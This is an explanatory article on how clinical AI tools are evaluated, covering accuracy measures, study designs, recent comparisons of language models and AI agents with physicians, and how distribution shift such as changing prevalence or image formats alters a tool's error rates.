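# Clinical AI compared with physicians, and why it can fail unexpectedly in practice

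## Clinical decision support and how its accuracy is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient a risk estimate, a finding, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a particular case. Long before machine learning, doctors made simpler assessments by adding up point scores on paper. Developers now fit most new tools to large collections of past cases, and these tools often match or beat physicians on the same test cases. In hospitals and clinics, some tools have kept the accuracy their developers measured, but others have lost much of it.

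The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices by December 2025. Radiology accounts for 78% of them according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), and 76.6% according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field.

### Risk scores, image readers and language models

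A risk score uses data from a patient's health record, such as age, diagnoses, blood results and blood pressure, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one within a stated time. A family doctor might use one to decide whether to offer a preventive drug. Hospital versions, such as sepsis alerts, run in the background and notify a nurse or doctor when the probability passes a set level.

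Image-reading systems analyze X-rays, scans, photographs or microscope slides. They flag a suspected finding, often marking its location, or assign the image a place in the reading queue. A radiologist or another specialist usually acts on this output.

Language models take in text, such as a case description, a whole record or a patient's question, and return text, such as a list of possible diagnoses, a plan or advice. The user may be a clinician, but Handler (2026) notes in *Clinical AI Has Boomed* that patients also use chatbots directly, with no professional overseeing the decision. The accuracy of these models is harder to measure. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that the answers vary with the wording of the prompt. The answers also rarely come with a probability that can be checked. Researchers therefore mark the answers right or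 wrong, or ask physicians to grade them.

### One thousand patients

Suppose a tool checks 1,000 patients for a disease that 20% of them have (the prevalence). The tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the patients who have the disease. Its specificity is also 90%, so it leaves 90% of the patients without the disease unflagged.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
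| Flagged | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A physician looking at an alert does not yet know whether the patient has the disease, so the useful number is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have it. If 180 of 260 flagged patients have the disease, the PPV is 69%. In a clinic where only 2% of patients have the disease, 20 of every 1,000 are ill. The same tool flags 18 of them, along with 98 of the 980 who are well. The PPV falls to 16%, though sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is even less useful in that clinic, because a tool that never flagged anyone would score 98%.

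Every cell of the table also depends on the reference standard used to decide who has the disease. This can be a biopsy, a laboratory test, the patient's later course or the opinion of experts, and experts disagree. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia. All seven agreed on 52. For the other 48, whether a tool has made an error depends partly on which radiologist's label is used. Pathologists also disagree, and *High Time for Pathology AI* lists the usual remedies, which are a consensus panel, additional stains or molecular tests, or the patient's eventual outcome if it was recorded.

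### Choosing a threshold

Most risk scores and image readers produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that number raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. *Development and validation of a novel risk prediction algorithm* reports this trade-off for a score that estimates the ten-year risk of oesophageal cancer from British general-practice records. Among 4.1 million patients, 5,014 developed the cancer. Flagging the 5% with the highest scores caught 30% of those cases. Flagging the top 10% caught 51%, which added 1,041 detected cancers and about 205,000 false alarms.

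Statistics cannot settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it is a medical question. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer that gets the right one. Clinicians from different countries put reasonable thresholds anywhere from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers).

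In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the 10% threshold flagged 578 women. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not, and the model missed 20 cancers. That gives a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 64% and a PPV of 72%. A measure called net benefit folds the exchange rate into a single figure. With *N* patients and threshold *t*, it is

net benefit = (true positives / *N*) − (false positives / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

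For ADNEX at 10% this comes to 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The model's gain is therefore equivalent to between one and two extra correctly treated cancers per 100 women. This is much less than one might expect from a sensitivity of 95%, because almost half of these women had cancer.

### Ranking patients and stating their risk

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sets the threshold aside. Form every possible pair of one patient with the disease and one without. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the patient with the disease, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures ranking and nothing else, as two invented models scoring the same six patients show:

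| Patient | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ill | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | Well | 70% | 35% |
| 3 | Ill | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | Well | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | Well | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | Well | 10% | 5% |

Two ill and four well patients make eight pairs of one ill and one well patient. Both models give the ill patient the higher risk in seven of them (the exception is patient 3 against patient 2), so both have an AUROC of 0.88. Model A's risks add up to 2.8 expected cases and Model B's to 1.4, compared with two actual cases. At a threshold of 50%, Model A flags three patients, including both who are ill, and Model B flags nobody. The mismatch in totals could be luck with six patients, but not with six thousand in the same proportions.

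Agreement between predicted and observed risk is calibration: of 100 patients given a 20% risk, about 20 should have the outcome. Statisticians commonly check it by fitting a line on the scale of log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

log-odds of the observed risk = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the predicted risk

To get the calibration intercept, researchers hold *b* at 1 and estimate *a*. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value means that the model overstates risk overall. To get the calibration slope, they let *b* vary as well. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, report a model for blocked coronary arteries that had both faults when tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, with an intercept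 of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. On its own, an intercept of −1.04 means that about 26% of patients given a 50% risk have the disease. A slope of 0.63, on its own, means that about 80% of patients given a 90% risk have the disease, as do about 20% of those given a 10% risk.

Errors like this change who gets treated. The same paper compares two British scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which researchers had tested on two million patients. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776. But at the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and NICE Framingham would select 206, because NICE Framingham overstated risk. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* found that none of the newer scores it tested was perfectly calibrated, and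 that for some scores the result depended on how the researchers defined cardiovascular disease.

A hospital with enough local data can correct a model's miscalibration by re-estimating the intercept and slope. This doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk, so fixing poor ranking requires a better model.

### What each kind of study can show

All these measures describe a tool's performance on one set of patients. How well they apply to other patients depends on where that set came from.

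The easiest way to test a model is on a held-out test set. Developers set aside some of the cases they have collected, often a random fifth, train the model on the rest, and then score it on the held-out cases. A drop in accuracy from the training cases to the held-out cases indicates overfitting, in which the model has learned noise peculiar to its training cases. But the held-out patients came from the same hospitals in the same years and were scanned on the same machines, so the test can't detect problems caused by anything that all the cases share.

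Testing a model on later data from the same hospital can show whether it stays accurate over time, but not whether it would work in another hospital. Researchers built several models to predict hospital-acquired kidney injury using data from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tracked the models' performance through 2012. The AUROC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overstated risk.

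External validation tests a fixed model, without refitting, on patients from a place that supplied none of its training data. Many statisticians also count later data from the original site as external. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress that the new patients should resemble the patients clinicians intend to use the tool on, and that most studies use whatever data is convenient. A good result in one place also doesn't guarantee a good result in another. When researchers tested a model that predicts death from COVID-19 in 24 cohorts across 16 countries, the average AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range for a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. Much of that spread comes from distribution shift, which is the difference between the data used to develop a tool and the data it is used on in practice.

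In a reader study, physicians and the tool judge the same cases, and researchers score both against the reference standard. The result shows which did better on those cases under those conditions, but not how either would do in ordinary practice, where disease may be rarer and the physician can question the patient or order another test. Many comparisons are even further from practice. Handler cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI in which nearly half used exam-style questions and 5% used data from real patients. Some studies also lack a reference standard independent of the humans being compared. Of 131 studies of tools that read eye images in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, 29 compared the tool with humans and had no other standard. This design cannot show that the tool is better than the humans, because any disagreement counts as the tool's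 error.

In a silent trial, a tool runs on live patients but clinicians don't see its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto in *The silent trial*. Their model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. On new patients between August and December 2020, it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged nearly every kidney. The new patients were younger and had more right-sided obstruction, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG. After the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC on the same patients rose to about 0.85. A retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent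 trial, though its specificity was 54%, compared with 69% in the original test.

A silent run can also reveal that inputs arrive late or not at all, or that the tool would raise more alerts than a ward could handle. Because nobody acts on the output, a silent run cannot show whether the tool would save time or change a decision.

Prospective studies in which clinicians see the tool's output and researchers record what follows begin to fill that gap. Silent runs, in which clinicians don't see the output, are also called prospective, and *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns against treating a prospective study as evidence of benefit when the tool influenced no decision. Even when clinicians see the output, a study without a comparison group cannot separate the tool's effect from that of other changes, such as a new staffing rota or a mild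 winter.

A randomised trial can show whether a clinical AI tool affects an outcome. Chance decides which patients, clinicians or wards get the tool, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the tool, at least in that setting and for the outcome measured. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found positive primary results in 70 of 86 trials, but a positive result may concern the number of lesions found rather than patients' health. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-authorised devices to registered studies, and just three of those had a primary outcome such as death, serious illness or daily functioning. The figure of 34 is probably too low, because the search relied on trial numbers printed in FDA summaries. Stanford HAI counted 536 papers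 on prospective trials of imaging AI in 2025, though these were not limited to authorised products.

### Known error rates and unexpected failures

An unexpected failure is an error or loss of accuracy in use that the tool's validation results gave no reason to predict. The 20 missed patients in the table of 1,000 were predictable, because a tool with 90% sensitivity misses about 10% of ill patients. A hospital can plan for these misses, for instance by continuing to investigate a patient who still looks ill after a negative result. Chance could also explain 25 misses. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the tool will miss between about 12 and 28 patients in most groups of 200 ill patients. The sensitivity measured in validation is also uncertain. In the Toronto kidney study, the first test gave a sensitivity of 92%, with a confidence interval from 81% to 100%.

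The fall in PPV from 69% to 16% is a less obvious case of unexpected failure. It may dismay the second clinic's staff, but anyone who knew the local prevalence could have calculated it beforehand. The Toronto model's collapse on PNG files could not have been predicted from its AUROC of 0.90. Similarly, a tool's overall sensitivity of 90% would not reveal that its misses were concentrated in one group of patients whose results nobody had examined separately.

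No one knows how often such failures happen. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues argue in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) that many of the most serious ones appear only after a tool has left its developers. They searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 empirical studies of how clinical AI fares after development, only some of which followed a tool in live use.

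## How AI systems have outscored physicians in controlled tests

Most early comparisons between AI and clinicians tested AI that reads medical images, and most had weak designs. Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019) reviewed them in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging*. Of the 82 studies they found, only 14 had tested the model and the clinicians on the same cases from outside the development data. In those 14, the models and clinicians performed about equally, with pooled sensitivity of 87.0% for the models and 86.4% for the clinicians, and specificity of 92.5% and 90.5%. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined 81 non-randomised comparisons in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*. Only six took place in a real clinical setting, and the median study compared the AI with four experts. Even so, 61 of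 the 81 abstracts described the AI as at least as good as the clinicians.

Four studies in *Science* and *Nature* in 2026 gave language models the wider task of reasoning from a patient's story to a diagnosis or a plan. The AI matched or beat the physicians in all four. Much of the debate about these studies concerns what the physicians could see, ask and look up.

### Emergency records as text

OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, work through intermediate steps before answering. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested them in six experiments in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Five used written cases, with the physicians' scores taken from earlier studies that used the same cases.

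The largest set was 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which are difficult hospital cases that the journal publishes for teaching. The preview version of o1 listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of them and ranked it first in 52%. Memory of the published cases probably doesn't explain this, because the model scored 80% on cases from before its training data ended and 74% on later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

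The model's lead over physicians varied widely by task. On five cases about treatment decisions, the model's median score was 89%, while physicians using their usual references had scored 34%. On six diagnostic cases that have never been public, it scored 97% and physicians 74%, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 40.9 points. In another set of 20 teaching cases, graders gave the model's written reasoning full marks 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 out of 80 for senior physicians. On the same cases, however, the model did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that doctors must not miss than physicians did.

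In the sixth experiment, the team picked 76 real patients at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and took the text of each record at three points in the visit. The full o1 model and two senior internists each offered up to five diagnoses at each point. Two other internists graded the lists without knowing their source, and gave credit if a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

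| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right or nearly right for 51 of the 76 patients, while the two physicians were for 42 and 38. By admission, the better physician was only two patients behind o1, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The blinding worked well. When asked to guess whether an answer came from a human or a machine, one grader chose "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. But the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the answers, so the exact accuracy figures depend on who graded them.

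The two competing physicians were internists rather than emergency physicians. They did not meet the patients, so they could not judge how distressed someone looked, and they could not view scans. Both the AI and the physicians also benefited from the judgement of the nurse or doctor who had decided what was important enough to record. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Emergency staff often care less about naming the disease than about who needs attention first, who needs a bed and what to do immediately.

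Still, the notes were unedited and came from ordinary patients, so the result is more persuasive than another high score on teaching cases. The listed funders were mostly public bodies and foundations, and OpenAI was not among them. One author works at Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI.

### Diagnosis one question at a time

In most of these tests, the model received the facts already assembled, whereas a doctor has to collect them, choosing each question or test based on the answers so far. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Microsoft, tests that process by turning 304 consecutive NEJM conference cases from 2017 to 2025 into interactive exercises.

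The participant, human or AI, first reads two or three sentences about a patient. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, low blood oxygen and shadows on his lungs. The participant can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the whole case and releases only what the participant asks for. A second model, the Judge, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the answer would lead to largely the same treatment as the published diagnosis. Other software estimates the bill at $300 a visit plus the list price of each test at a large US health system.

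An evaluation like this can easily give away clues to the diagnosis. At first, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a participant ordered a test that the original doctors had never run, which implied that the participant was on the wrong track. The team therefore had the Gatekeeper generate plausible results that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had given the diagnosis away.

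Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), instructs one language model to play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After each round, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

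One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, o3 considered a toxin in the first round and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, a test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

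The 21 physicians who took the test practised in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same chat interface as the AI on the 56 most recent cases. They had no limit on time or the number of tests they could order, and spent about 12 minutes on a case. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online source.

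On average, the physicians got 19.9% of cases right, and the best of them got 41%. MAI-DxO, running on o3, scored between 79.9% and 85.5% in its main configurations, depending on how freely it could order tests. Most of its lead over the physicians came from o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel of five. Even GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason step by step before answering, scored 49.3% with a minimal prompt. The panel mainly saved money, matching o3's accuracy while cutting the cost of a work-up from $7,850 to about $2,400.

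### What changed when physicians could look things up

Nori and colleagues banned online sources because the NEJM cases are online, so a search might have found the answer. They conceded that real doctors consult references, colleagues and now language models. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) called the ban a basic flaw because textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues are central to modern practice. They also thought 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

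The version that *Science* published in October 2026 addressed part of the first objection. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that it included general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (DoNews, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives the detailed figures.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 *Science* paper |
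|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | o3 | GPT-5 |
| Underlying model alone | 78.6%, $7,850 a case | 78.9%, $8,409 a case |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9%, $4,735 | 83.2%, $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9%, $2,396 | 80.9%, $2,241 |
| Physicians without references | 19.9%, $2,963 | about 22% |
| Physicians with references | not tested | about 36%, $4,725 |

The AI's advantage fell from about four to one to a little over two to one, nearly all because the physicians scored higher. Microsoft had also switched the underlying model from o3 to GPT-5, but this changed MAI-DxO's accuracy by little more than a point. Access to references appears to have added about 14 points to the physicians' score, so Carvalho and colleagues were right that the ban on them mattered. Even with references, the physicians scored 47 points lower than MAI-DxO, although some of them might have been able to find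 the answers to the cases online.

Lapid reports that work-ups cost less when the orchestrator, MAI-DxO, designs them, but this depends on whether it has a budget limit. With no limit, MAI-DxO spent more per case than the physicians who had references. When given a limit, it spent less than half as much as they did, and its accuracy fell by only about two points.

The *Science* paper added 325 cases from emergency patients. MAI-DxO scored about 80% on these and the physicians about 47%, a narrower gap than on the NEJM cases.

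The 21 physicians in the preprint were generalists working alone, which is a more serious objection to the comparison than their small number. They produced 764 diagnoses between them, and the best scored about half as well as MAI-DxO, so an unlucky sample could hardly explain a gap of 60 points. But a family doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist rather than expect to finish the work-up. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether it is fair to compare such a system with one physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. The physicians in the *Science* paper also worked alone.

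Two other possible sources of bias in the preprint probably had little effect on its results. The AI was scored on all 304 cases and the physicians on only 56, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. The Judge ran on o3, the same model that powered MAI-DxO, so it might have favoured answers in its own style. But when Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half of them from humans, they disagreed with the Judge on five, and in four of those the Judge had been too strict.

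The choice of patients is harder to excuse, because none of the 304 was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nobody in the test would fall in the "no disease" column of the table of 1,000 patients, so it could not measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a tension headache. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives and do not know whether the gains extend to everyday conditions.

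### Managing a patient in a simulation

Two *Nature* papers from June 2026 tested treatment as well as diagnosis. MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an AI agent that works inside a sandboxed copy of a hospital's electronic record system. It takes a history, orders and interprets tests, prescribes drugs, schedules operations and plans admissions. Ferber and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* that MIRA diagnosed more accurately than physicians in simulations built from real cases.

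*Nature* also published the referees' reports in a *Peer Review File*. The reports concern the first draft, in which the system was called AIDOC, and some of their criticisms came to nothing or may have been addressed by later changes. They also describe the comparison in detail. The team had selected 574 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records, each with one of eight diagnoses such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pulmonary embolism. Six physicians worked through 311 of the cases under the same conditions as the AI. A language model played the patient and answered from the written history. Physical examination findings came from the record, and the diagnosis at discharge was the reference standard.

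All three referees objected to the choice of physicians. Four of the six were residents, who are still in specialist training, and the other two were subspecialists. None was a board-certified emergency physician, the kind of doctor who usually handles such cases. The authors had argued in the draft that specialists were a particularly demanding comparison. One referee suggested that they claim only that the AI outperformed six physicians in a simulated record system.

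The test environment drew criticism as well. If a participant ordered a test that the patient had never had, the system returned "N/A", a kind of reply that Microsoft's team had removed because it gave participants a clue. Both the AI and the physicians had access to the clue, but they may not have exploited it equally. The study team had also excluded patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous. Every remaining patient had been ill enough to need admission, so a system that admitted everyone would have made no mistakes about admission.

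Some of the AI's largest leads in the draft came from how answers were scored. The AI scored 94.6% on matching the drugs a patient already took, while the physicians scored 5.1%. The AI was instructed to list every drug, but a physician could write "continue home meds", a normal instruction that was scored as no match. The AI ran on GPT-4o, and language models from the same family did much of the marking. Only the model that marked diagnoses had been checked against human graders.

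The AI also ordered more of the blood tests that appeared in the original records (51.1%, compared with 34.6% for the physicians) and more of the relevant procedures (52.8%, compared with 37.0%). For diagnostic tests, the authors used a measure that penalises unnecessary orders, and they argued from the results that the AI was efficient as well as thorough. One referee suggested that the AI simply had a lower threshold for testing. In a real hospital, this can waste resources and turn up incidental findings that lead to more tests. The draft had no penalty for excess procedures, so ordering more of them could only help the AI's score.

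The published abstract reports on medication safety and whether admission decisions were appropriate, both of which the referees had found missing from the draft. It also says prospective, real-world studies are still needed.

The other *Nature* paper, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin et al., 2026), tested AMIE, a conversational system from Google. It compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each spanning several visits. Actors played the patients and communicated by text chat, so neither AMIE nor the physicians could examine them. Specialist physicians then graded the management plans without knowing who had written them. One of the MIRA paper's referees recommended actors as a better test of history-taking, because when a language model plays the patient by reciting a written history, the task is reduced to extracting information.

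AMIE's plans were at least as good overall as the physicians'. They specified treatments and tests more precisely and followed clinical guidelines more closely. They followed guidelines more closely partly because the team had written the scenarios around British clinical guidance and AMIE retrieves guidelines while it composes a plan. Following a guideline is usually good medicine, but there are good reasons to treat some patients differently. The patients in these scenarios were actors, so there were no outcomes to show whether departing from a guideline was wise.

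### What the results establish about written cases

There is strong evidence that a good language model names the right disease more often than a generalist physician working alone, when given a written account of a patient or a simulated patient who answers typed questions. Different teams have found this on teaching cases and on real emergency records. The lead remained when graders did not know whose answers they were reading, and when physicians could look things up. It is also unlikely to be specific to one product, since Nori and colleagues improved the scores of models from several companies with the same panel of five roles. Some of the models were out of date before the results appeared. For example, OpenAI had replaced o1 by the time Brodeur and colleagues published.

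The evidence on treatment is weaker. A diagnosis can usually be checked against a reference standard, but simulations score a treatment plan by how closely it matches a guideline, an expert's answer or what the original doctors did. One of MIRA's referees pointed out that nobody had established whether the care in the hospital records was ideal. A system could therefore lose marks for improving on that care.

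### How the choice of test affects the winner

The choice of questions and how answers are graded can also change which AI system ranks first. OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that answers physicians' clinical questions, competes with general-purpose models for the same users. In a blinded 2026 comparison, 149 US physicians judged its answers against those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The main test used 620 real questions from doctors, each graded by physicians in the relevant specialty. They preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria, including accuracy and source quality, and its wins exceeded its losses by 25 to 39 percentage points.

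Vishwanath and colleagues (2025) had found the reverse in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They gave 1,000 items to two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and to three general-purpose models. The general-purpose models did better, and GPT-5 came first. The items came from MedQA, which has questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and HealthBench, which has health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians.

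The source of the questions gave each winner something of an advantage. The 620 questions in the first comparison came from OpenEvidence's own platform, so they were the kind it was built to answer. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, also created HealthBench. But the source of the questions can't fully explain the results, because physicians also preferred OpenEvidence on 187 questions taken from HealthBench. The two studies also used different model versions and marking methods. A physician choosing between two answers may value a clear citation that a checklist doesn't reward.

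Studies also disagree about how well models handle the start of a case. Brodeur and colleagues found o1's widest lead at triage, when there was least information. Rao and colleagues, in a 2026 *JAMA Network Open* paper, seem to have found the opposite. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, every model tested failed more than 80% of the time at listing the possible diagnoses, but less than 40% of the time at naming the final one. Rao concluded that the models struggle at the open-ended start of a case.

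These findings conflict less than they first appear to. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, o1 also did worst at triage, though the physicians it was compared with did even worse there. A failure rate above 80% is still much higher than o1's 33%, but the two teams used different cases and models, and Brodeur and colleagues gave credit if any one of five suggestions came very close. A stricter scoring rule would have lowered o1's score, and presumably the physicians' scores too.

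More written cases would settle few of these disputes, and the review that Handler cites showed that studies on real patient data are still scarce. Microsoft will next test MAI-DxO in the emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess. DoNews reports that patients there will talk to the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessment of who needs care first with the physicians' assessments.

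## How distribution shift changes a model's errors

When a tool moves from one group of patients to another, its error rate can change even though the software stays the same. Most people in an emergency waiting room, for example, have something milder and more common than the diseases in the NEJM cases. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) traces the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease and it failed on data from elsewhere. A few local figures are sometimes enough to predict how the errors will change, but in other cases the prediction requires collecting new outcomes.

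### Which part of the data changes

Statisticians describe a group of patients with a joint distribution, written P(X, Y). X is everything the tool receives about a patient, such as blood results or the pixels of a scan. Y is the outcome or label, such as whether the patient has cancer. The distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

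P(X) is the mix of patients, and P(Y given X) is the risk of illness for a patient with particular features. P(Y) is the prevalence of the illness, and P(X given Y) is how those features are distributed among ill patients and among well patients.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) sort shifts in medical images into five kinds. They treat the patient's anatomy as a separate variable that an image records imperfectly, so they can distinguish a change in patients' bodies from a change of scanner. In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) also describe concept shift, a change in the relation between features and outcome.

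| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | P(X), through the mix of patients | The new clinic's patients are older |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | Influenza is common in January and rare in July |
| Concept | P(Y given X) | A new treatment improves survival among patients with the same test results |
| Manifestation | P(X given Y), through the anatomy | The same disease causes different changes in the body |
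| Acquisition | How the anatomy becomes an image | The hospital buys a different scanner |
| Annotation | How people label a given image | Trainees replace senior radiologists as labellers |

The switch from JPEG to PNG files that broke the Toronto kidney model was an acquisition shift. Moving a model between hospitals usually involves several kinds of shift at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists differences in scanner, prevalence and population between two public collections of chest X-rays.

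*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* considers all five of Castro and colleagues' kinds of distribution shift relevant to a model that was trained at Duke University and lost accuracy elsewhere. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, from iCAD. The iCAD data included only two benign masses, so they provided almost no information about the model's specificity.

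Shifts that occur together can also mislead a model during training. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men and then used on ordinary hospital scans of older men. If age and image quality vary together in the data, the model may learn a shortcut, using image quality to predict cancer.

### When the disease is rarer

A change in prevalence has the most predictable effect. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same,

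PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This is why the PPV of the tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity fell from 69% to 16% when prevalence dropped from 20% to 2%. For every 1,000 patients, staff at the second clinic would see 116 alerts instead of 260, but about five in six would be wrong.

Screening involves even rarer findings. Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, progresses to cancer in well under 1% of patients a year. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to detect early neoplasia, meaning cancer or the abnormal growth that precedes it, in patients with this condition. The organisers scored each entry at a ratio of 100 normal images to one with neoplasia, and measured the PPV at the threshold that detected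 90% of the neoplasia.

One team's model had an AUROC of 0.83 in the development phase but a PPV of 1.5%, or about 66 false alarms for each true one. On a full dataset in which roughly one image in ten showed neoplasia, its AUROC was almost the same (0.82), but its PPV was 16.3%. Most of that elevenfold difference came from the mix of images.

Another team's model averaged an AUROC of 0.95 in cross-validation on the training images, which came from two Dutch centres. On a separate development set, its AUROC was 0.77 and its PPV was 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for flagging images at random. Low prevalence explains the low PPV but not the fall in AUROC, which the team attributed to differences in imaging conditions and centres.

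Family doctors often see a disease earlier and in a milder form than hospital doctors do. Sensitivity may then fall along with prevalence, making the true PPV lower than the 16% calculated by assuming that ill patients are similar in both settings.

### Correcting a predicted risk

Prevalence also affects the risk that a tool reports for each patient. Suppose the tool gives a patient a 50% risk, and its developers calibrated it where 20% of patients had the disease. The patient's odds are 1 to 1, while the odds for an average patient there were 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The patient's features have therefore multiplied the odds by four. At a clinic with a prevalence of 2%, an average patient's odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by four gives 0.082, which is a risk of about 7.5%. In general,

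new odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old prevalence)

In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested this correction on models that predict whether an infection will resist an antibiotic before the laboratory result arrives. They trained models at three US medical centres and applied them to a fourth, leaving out each centre in turn. The correction improved calibration in 15 of 20 comparisons. On average, the gap between predicted and observed risk shrank from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points. In the five comparisons where prevalence differed by at least three points, the gap shrank from 6.1 to 3.7.

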